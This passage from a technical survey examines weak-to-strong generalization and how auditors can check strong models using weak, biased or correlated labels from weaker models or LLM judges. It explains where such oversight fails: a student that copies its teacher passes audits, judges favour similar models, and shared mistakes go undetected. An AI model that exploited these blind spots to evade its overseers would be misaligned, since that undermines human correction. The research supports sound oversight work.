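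Suppose the true rates in the example are instead 0.75 and 0.65. The teacher still predicts 0.8 and 0.7, so the student still predicts 0.95 and 0.55, and the misfit is still 0.0225. The true difference between A and B is now 0.1, which matches the difference in the teacher's predictions, but the student's predictions differ by 0.4. The error rises from 0.0025 for the teacher to 0.025 for the student, an increase exactly equal to the student's earlier improvement.

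Nothing in the teacher's labels or the student's forecasts distinguishes these cases. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give a general formula. For a student that finds the closest member of a linear class,

gain = (part of the teacher's error outside the class) − (part of the truth outside the class)

with both parts measured as mean squares. If the truth is in the class, the second part is zero and the formula reduces to the misfit result. In the reversed example, the teacher's error is entirely inside the class and part of the truth is outside.

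Charikar and colleagues saw this reversal when they swapped the roles of their large and small networks. The misfit then measured how much accuracy the student lost. They also saw it without a swap when they cut the pretraining data from ten tasks with 2,000 samples each to five tasks with 250 each. The small network then learned better features than the large one. In this theory, a model is "strong" if its features make the truth easy to express, and a model with more parameters may not have such features.

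Unlabelled data isn't enough, in general, to decide whether training on a teacher's labels will help. Li and Cai construct two situations with the same inputs, the same two teachers and the same students. Training on one teacher's labels raises the error by 1 in one situation and lowers it by 3 in the other. Without correct labels, any decision procedure must be wrong at least half the time in one of the two situations.

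A few correct labels can settle the question. In the example with A and B, the teacher's and student's squared losses differ by 0.0225 on average, in one direction or the other. An auditor would need roughly 120 to 150 true outcomes for the expected difference to reach two standard errors. Li and Cai prove that, when there are several teachers to combine, the number of correct labels required depends on how many directions of disagreement among the resulting students remain unresolved. There are always fewer of these directions than teachers, however many features the student has.

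They also show that a teacher's accuracy is a poor guide to how much to trust it. In two cases, the teachers have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether the largest errors fall outside the student's class. A teacher with large errors that the student will filter out can be more useful than a more accurate teacher whose errors the student will copy.

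### Other losses and other classes

The original theorem covers squared error, while language models usually train with logarithmic loss. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend it to Bregman divergences, a family of distance-like measures. These arise naturally from proper losses. If the true rate is q and the forecast is v, the expected loss exceeds the lowest possible by

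H(v) + (q − v)H'(v) − H(q)

which is a Bregman divergence. For squared loss it is (v − q)². The extension still needs a convex class, which a neural network that outputs probabilities usually doesn't have. The paper therefore also considers a student that is a weighted average of k strong models, and proves a similar inequality with an extra error term that shrinks as k grows.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, need neither a convex class nor one that contains the truth. They treat both models as random, since a different training sample would have produced a different teacher and a different student, and they average over this randomness. For squared loss, their result is

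student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit + 2√(student's error × G)

where G is the mean squared gap between the student and an average teacher. The average is over all the teachers that could have led to this particular student. The extra term comes from the same cross term as before, the correlation between the student's error and its disagreement with the teacher.

The bound is most useful when teachers vary a lot from one training sample to another. If there is only one possible teacher, the average teacher is that teacher, and G equals the misfit. The bound then follows from the triangle inequality and holds for any three functions, so it can't explain a gain. When teachers vary, a student close to their average avoids most of the errors specific to each teacher but keeps the errors they share. Xu and colleagues prove that this happens in one ridge regression model. As the student grows,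 G goes to zero while the misfit stays positive, so a large enough student beats its teacher on average.

### Why doesn't the student copy the mistakes?

In the misfit theory, the student can't represent some of the teacher's mistakes. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) offers a rival explanation, in which copying a mistake would force the student to make others. Suppose the teacher mislabels a film review but correctly labels many close paraphrases of it. If the student gives similar texts the same label, copying the mistake would mean mislabeling the paraphrases too, so it would match fewer of the teacher's labels overall.

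The theory needs a measure of how well the teacher's mistakes connect to its correct labels. Take a sizeable set of correctly labelled examples and find the mislabelled examples that are neighbours of something in the set. The expansion c is the share of all mislabelled examples found this way, divided by the share of all correctly labelled examples in the set, for the worst set that matters. If the teacher's error rate is α and the student always treats neighbours alike, then under some further conditions

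student's error rate ≤ disagreement with the teacher + α(1 − 1.5c)

More disagreement with the teacher raises the bound on the student's error here, whereas a larger misfit guaranteed a larger gain in the other theory. The two results don't contradict each other because they make different assumptions. This bound is loose, however. Even a perfect student disagrees with the teacher on a fraction α of the examples, so the bound on its error rate is α(2 − 1.5c), which is below the teacher's error rate only if c is more than two-thirds.

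Lang and colleagues tested the theory on film reviews. The teacher was a crude rule that labeled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", labeled it negative if "horrible" appeared more often, and gave no label in a tie. The student was a linear classifier that used sentence features from a pretrained language model.

| Reviews the rule labelled | Expansion c | Teacher's error rate | Student's error rate | Bound (tighter version) |
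|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.848 | 11% | 4% | 5% |
| Positive | 0.497 | 33% | 35% | 37% |

The student's figures are the worst of five training runs. It corrected most of the mistakes on negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive ones, which is consistent with the expansion figures. On reviews that the rule hadn't labelled, its error rates were 16% and 29%. This is encouraging evidence for the explanation, but it comes from a single dataset and a very simple teacher. The researchers could also only estimate the expansion, because finding the worst set exactly would take too long.

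Both the student's features and its training mattered. A classifier that only counts words could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", fit the teacher's labels perfectly, and learn nothing else.

Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman object in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) that this explanation leaves out students that do fit the teacher's mistakes. A large network can memorise wrong labels on its training examples and still answer correctly on new ones (benign overfitting). In their analysis, the student repeats a mistake on new examples only if the mistake matches the main patterns in its internal features. They use the overlap between the two models' features, and no correct labels, to predict which pairs will work well. These predictions tracked performance in experiments with 52 language models. Li and Cai's impossibility result doesn't rule this out,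 because the prediction relies on extra assumptions about the features and about how well the strong model could do with correct labels.

### Will a strong enough student imitate its teacher?

The same doubt applies to all of these explanations. A sufficiently capable student should be able to predict what its teacher would say, including the mistakes, and with unlimited labels, doing so would fit the labels best. The student would then have no misfit with its teacher and no gain over it. Burns and colleagues accept that unlimited data should lead to perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. A student that is merely larger than its teacher may not be able to imitate it perfectly, since reproducing another network's particular mistakes can be harder than doing the task well. That could be why the larger students in their experiments copied fewer mistakes, but it is not a reason to expect the trend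 to continue indefinitely.

Stopping training early is one way to keep the student from imitating the teacher. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies networks with one random, fixed layer and one trained layer. The teacher has a limited number of neurons and is as good as that number allows. The student has infinitely many, so it can represent the teacher exactly, and the misfit inequality does not guarantee any improvement over the teacher once training is complete.

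However, the student learns some patterns faster than others. If the truth consists of patterns that the network learns quickly, the student learns them before it picks up most of the teacher's mistakes, which lie in patterns it learns slowly. If training stops at the right time, the student's error is on the order of the square of the teacher's. For example, a teacher's error of 0.01 would become 0.0001, up to a constant factor. No stopping time can improve on this order. If training continues, the student eventually reproduces the teacher.

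The result applies in the limit of high-dimensional data. For the standard type of neuron, it also assumes, without proof, that the random features behave like Gaussian ones, although simulations agree closely. The improvement can be smaller if different parts of the truth need different stopping times. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, found a similar pattern in a student whose features also change during training. With plentiful data, the student reached almost perfect accuracy while its predictions still differed from many of the teacher's labels. Training it until it fitted all the labels brought its error back close to the teacher's.

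Without correct labels, it is hard to tell when to stop training the student. On the language tasks of Burns and colleagues, stopping when the student did best on correct labels raised the PGR by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end. Stopping when the student best matched the teacher's held-out labels gave only about a third of that improvement. An auditor with a small set of true outcomes could help by checking at intervals whether the student's errors have begun to correlate with its disagreements with the teacher.

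The most common explanation for the original results is that the large model had already learned most of what it needed in pretraining. Its training text included people doing similar tasks well, so the weak labels mainly had to indicate which ability to use. If so, there is less reason to expect success on tasks that no person can do. Burns and colleagues give this as one reason their experiments may be easier than supervising a superhuman model. They also note that such a model will probably have learned much about how people judge things, which would make its human teachers easier to imitate than the small models were.

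## What can an auditor conclude without reliable labels?

A student that imitates its teacher closely will pass any audit that relies on the teacher's labels. The theorem on loss prediction assumes a sample of true outcomes, but the auditor of a much stronger model may have only its own judgments or those of another weak model.

Let t be a weak label, either a yes/no verdict or a probability. Because y − p equals (t − p) + (y − t), every test function c satisfies

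E[c (y − p)] = E[c (t − p)] + E[c (y − t)]

The auditor wants to know the left side. It can estimate E[c (t − p)] from weak labels, but the label bias, E[c (y − t)], depends on true outcomes. Collecting more weak labels makes the estimate of E[c (t − p)] more precise but does not change the label bias.

In the two-group case, the true rates are 0.9 in A and 0.5 in B, and a test returns 1 on A and −1 on B. Suppose the weak labels are "yes" for 70% of each group.

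| Predictions for A and B | Measured: E[c (t − p)] | Label bias: E[c (y − t)] | Truth: E[c (y − p)] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.7 (wrong) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 (right) | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The wrong predictor passes the audit and the right one fails. The usual repair would move the correct predictions to 0.7 and raise the average squared loss from 0.17 to 0.21. A loss predictor fitted to these labels would also appear to beat the right predictor's self-estimate by 0.0128, twice the real advantage available against the wrong predictor. On true outcomes, it would do worse than the self-estimate by the same amount.

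The label bias has the same form as a multicalibration error, with t in place of p. If the labels' multicalibration error over the auditor's tests is at most δ, the audit is off by at most δ on every test. So the labels don't have to be right in each case. A teacher that forecasts 0.9 for everyone in A and 0.5 for everyone in B doesn't distinguish who within each group will have the event, but an audit against its forecasts gives the correct answer. But the auditor must know that its labels are multicalibrated, which is the same property it was trying to check in the strong predictor.

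### Auditing a student with its teacher's labels

For a student s that has fitted its teacher as closely as a linear class allows, t − s has zero correlation with every function g in the class, so the decomposition gives

E[g (y − s)] = E[g (y − t)]

On these tests the student's errors are exactly its teacher's, and an audit against the teacher's labels misses all of them.

*Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound that doesn't require a linear class. For a yes/no event, the two models' ordinary calibration errors differ by at most √(1 − e^(−D)), where D is the average KL divergence, the extra logarithmic loss from using the student's forecasts if the teacher's are right.

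The bound is false as stated. Suppose A and B are groups of equal size, and the event happens in 90% of A cases and 50% of B cases. The teacher predicts 0.7 for everyone, so it is calibrated. The student predicts 0.71 for A and 0.69 for B, so its calibration error is 0.19. D is about 0.00024, so the bound would allow a difference of only 0.015. Ordinary calibration error can change a lot when predictions change only slightly, because a small change can separate cases that used to share a prediction. The student does inherit the teacher's calibration on a fixed test of the input, since the two models' correlations with that test can differ by at most the average size of t − s, which is 0.01 here.

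Yao and colleagues found that larger models trained on a weaker model's labels inherited traits that improved their calibration but reduced their accuracy. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to recognise the less harmful of two responses. The smallest Pythia model was the least accurate of its family but the best calibrated. As larger students trained for longer on its labels, their accuracy and calibration error both fell towards the teacher's. GPT-2-XL ended up less accurate than its small teacher.

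### Models that make the same mistakes

An auditor could take labels from a model that had no part in training the strong one. If two models give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one is wrong, so their rate of disagreement is a lower bound on the sum of their error rates. Their rate of agreement doesn't give an upper bound, because both can make the same mistake.

Language models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

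*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* measured how much more two models' answers overlap than their accuracies would produce by chance. Nine judge models then marked free-text answers without seeing the solutions, and all nine favoured models similar to themselves. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small model had scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model 51%. After adjusting for accuracy, similarity still correlated with a judge's score at 0.35 to 0.65. A test that used these judges' marks as labels would therefore have label bias that depends on which model wrote the answer.

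Students more similar to their teachers also tended to gain less from training on weak labels, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain, or −0.35 after adjusting for the gap in accuracy. The teachers also contributed knowledge of their own. On questions that the teacher got right and a strong model trained on correct labels got wrong, the student trained on weak labels was right 42.2% of the time. These are correlations, and the researchers note that proving causation would require making a model less similar without making it less capable.

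The problem seems to get worse as models become more capable. Among 130 models from different developers, the more accurate ones made mistakes that were more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern in a set of 349 models.

Polling many models helps less than it seems to. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences relate, and took the majority view of 100 people as the truth. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, they are worth

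k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. With φ = 0.391, the nine judges were worth 2.18, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single judge. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges would have been right in 99.99% of such cases. Some sentence pairs are ambiguous, but differences in difficulty, as measured by how much people disagreed, explained only 6.8% of the shortfall.

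Correlations between errors in probability forecasts should be interpreted more cautiously. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three language models on 568 forecasting questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Part of any such correlation is unavoidable because both errors depend on the same random outcome. For example, two models that always forecast 0.5 have perfectly correlated errors even when 0.5 is the true rate.

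No analysis of the labels alone can reveal a mistake that all the labellers share. Li and Cai prove this by showing that adding any function to the truth and subtracting it from every labeller's error leaves all the labels unchanged. For example, ten labellers that all report 70% in both groups agree perfectly but have the same label bias of 0.2.

Li and Cai show that with three or more teachers, unlabelled data can determine how to weight them except for one unknown number, which a few true labels can supply. This requires each teacher's errors to be uncorrelated with what the student learns from the others. That condition is hard to believe for language models because their mistakes are so similar, and unlabelled data cannot confirm it.

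### When the relation to the truth is known

Even random mistakes bias an audit. Suppose a labeller gives the wrong answer in 20% of cases, whatever the input. It reports the event in 74% of A and 50% of B, so the audit of the constant 0.7 measures a correlation of 0.12 instead of 0.2. An auditor that knows the error rate can correct for this by subtracting 0.2 from each reported rate and dividing by 0.6, which recovers the true rates of 0.9 and 0.5.

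*Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (Futami and Ishida, 2026) extends this idea to many kinds of weak label. For each kind, it rewrites E[c (y − p)] using quantities the auditor can observe. In the table, π is the overall rate of the event and E₊ is an average over cases where the event happened.

| What the auditor has | What it must know | How it computes E[c (y − p)] |
|---|---|---|
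| Some positive cases and an unlabelled sample | π | π E₊[c] − E[c p] |
| Two unlabelled samples with different shares of positives | π and both shares | A weighted combination of the two samples |
| Positive cases only, each with its true rate p* | π | π E₊[c (1 − p/p*)] |

The first row works because E[c y] is the overall rate, π, multiplied by the average of c among positives, E₊[c]. In the two-group case, 64.3% of positives are in A and 35.7% are in B, so E₊[c] = 0.286. Multiplying by π = 0.7 gives E[c y] = 0.2. Since E[c p] is zero, the auditor recovers the true correlation without any confirmed negatives.

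The corrections are accurate only if their inputs are. An auditor that believed π was 0.6 would conclude that this predictor, which is calibrated, was 0.1 too high overall. The positives must also be a random sample of all positives, and failures reported by users, for example, rarely are. In the second setting, the correction divides by the difference between the two samples' shares of positives, so shares of 55% and 45% magnify the noise about tenfold.

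If these conditions hold, the number of weakly labeled cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests, as it does with true labels. The number the repair algorithm needs grows with the required precision at the same rate for weak and true labels.

Futami and Ishida tried this with six kinds of predictor on four tabular datasets. In the first two settings, the error estimated from weak labels was usually close to the error measured with true labels. Corrections based on weak labels could also improve predictors trained on true labels. The third setting, which is the most like an audit with a weak model's forecasts, gave less reliable estimates, probably because the true rates came from another model's estimates. In the first two settings, they derived the weak labels from the true ones by a known rule, so the experiment didn't test how well anyone would guess the rule in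 practice.

An auditor can instead estimate the relation from a few true labels. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does this for language-model judges by measuring how often a judge accepts good answers and how often it accepts bad ones. These overall rates can correct an overall score, but not an audit of groups.

Suppose the labeller in the two-group case misses two-ninths of the positives in A and marks 40% of the negatives in B as positive. It then marks 70% of each group as positive. Pooled over both groups, it accepts 85.7% of positives and 33.3% of negatives. Correcting with these pooled rates gives a rate of 0.7 in both A and B, so the wrong predictor passes again.

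Another idea is to have the strong model improve the weak labels before anyone uses them. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) analyse this in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, treating a language model as a mixture of hidden concepts, each with its own way of answering. In their model, the task uses these concepts in different proportions from the original training data, and the weak labels are biased. Training on the weak labels then doesn't converge to the right answers, however many labels there are.

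Refinement, in which the strong model sees the weak labels as examples and writes new ones, doesn't converge either. Suppose the event has a rate of 0.9 under the concept the task calls for, but the strong model infers that concept only 80% of the time and otherwise uses one with a rate of 0.5. The refined labels then have a rate of 0.82, and adding more of them won't bring it closer to 0.9. Somerstep and colleagues also construct a procedure that does converge, by separating the mixture mathematically. This procedure assumes that the form of the distributions is known, and they present it as proof that better methods are possible rather than as a method to use.

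An auditor can sometimes detect biased labels without any true ones, because mistakes in part of a group conflict with the group's other labels. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) found such conflicts when the bias was moderate. The signal weakened as the bias spread to the whole group, because labels that are all wrong in the same way don't conflict with each other.

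### Learning when a weak label is right

An auditor may have true labels for one set of questions but not for the set it cares about. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) uses the labelled set to train a small network that estimates, from a weak teacher's last-layer activations, the probability that the teacher's answer is correct. This network is a kind of loss predictor for the teacher. The researchers then use it to score the teacher's answers to unlabelled questions, and train a student only on the answers with the highest scores. The table shows the students' accuracy. Each student received the same number of labels, whether random, trusted or true.

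| Task | Student | Before training | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | OLMo2-13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| General knowledge | Qwen3-14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Competition mathematics | Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Chess puzzles | OLMo2-13B | 0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3-14B | 0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |

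Labels that are good enough for training may still be too poor for an audit. In mathematics, only 69% of the trusted answers were correct, yet the student gained about 91% as much from them as from true labels. Even random weak labels gave it 84%. But with 31% of the trusted answers wrong, the label bias on the trusted cases could be as large as 0.31. In general knowledge, 98% of the trusted answers were correct, which limits the bias to 0.02, so an auditor could draw firm conclusions about the trusted cases there.

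An auditor who checked only the cases with trusted labels would learn nothing about the others. In one test, only 16.1% of cases passed a cutoff chosen with a small labelled set and meant to keep the share of wrong labels below 10%. In chess, the trusted puzzles were easier than average. A strong model is likely to make mistakes more often on cases its weak teacher can't handle, so the filter would remove many of the cases an auditor most needs to see.

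The trust functions also did worse when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. This limits their use for auditing work that nobody can check, because there may be no labelled examples of the same kind to learn from.

Reference answers can have label bias too. The dataset counted some of the trusted chess moves as mistakes, but a chess engine often rated these moves above the official solutions. Replacing them with the official solutions made the students slightly worse.

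### What a few true labels can repair

An auditor with a small set of true outcomes can estimate both parts of the decomposition. It measures E[c (t − p)] on a large pool of weak labels and the label bias on the small set, then adds the two. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference, and the estimate is right on average no matter how bad the weak labels are.

Weak labels may not greatly reduce the number of true outcomes an auditor needs. The labels above that miss some positives in A and add false ones in B are right 80% of the time in each group. Without them, the group test needs about 17 true outcomes, as before. Adding unlimited weak labels reduces this to 16, or to 11 if the auditor gives them the best possible weight, about one half. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce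 the number of true labels needed by more than half. This limit usually applies to a weak auditor of a strong model.

An auditor can save more labels when there are many related questions. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, 2026) uses true labels from related tasks or subgroups to improve the correction for each one. In an audit of what language models told people about the 2024 US election, this method substantially narrowed the confidence intervals where labels were scarce.

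The auditor can also use true labels to correct the weak ones before the audit. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies a multicalibration algorithm to a language model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, using human preferences as the true labels. This reduced the model's bias and improved its predictions on five benchmarks.

The algorithm uses only a numerical summary of each case, and the paper also proves that a bias can remain if the summary fails to capture both the group and the judge's errors in it. In the worst case, a judge that always gives 0.5 can be perfectly calibrated yet wrong by up to 0.5 in a group that makes up half the population. Adding group membership to the summary removes this part of the bias. A few true labels therefore work best when the auditor already suspects where the weak labels are wrong.

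An auditor who wrongly suspects a bias can make a judge's rankings worse by correcting for it. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) adjusts a judge's rankings to remove a preference for long answers. On a dataset where longer answers did rank higher, the share of the top two answers found fell from 0.58 to 0.52 after the adjustment.

Searching for unsuspected errors takes more labels. In Li and Cai's simulations, the auditor had to determine whether training on each of a set of label mixtures would help. When the mixtures were all alike, about 100 to 110 true labels were enough for any number of mixtures from 2 to 256. When they were unrelated, the number of labels needed rose from 175 for 2 mixtures to 749 for 256. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) shows that estimating a given predictor's multicalibration error can also be computationally harder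 than learning a new multicalibrated predictor.

Small groups are a further problem if the auditor picks cases at random. A group that makes up 1% of the population has a 37% chance of not appearing among 100 labelled cases. If predictions for the group are off by 0.2, the auditor needs about 20 labels from the group to detect this, which means labelling about 2,000 cases from the whole population. Sampling the group directly requires far fewer labels, but the auditor has to know which group to sample.

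An auditor who labels only the cases where the models disagree will never find a mistake they all share. In Kohli's data, 9.1% of the unanimous verdicts were wrong, so checking 32 of them at random would have given a 95% chance of finding at least one error.
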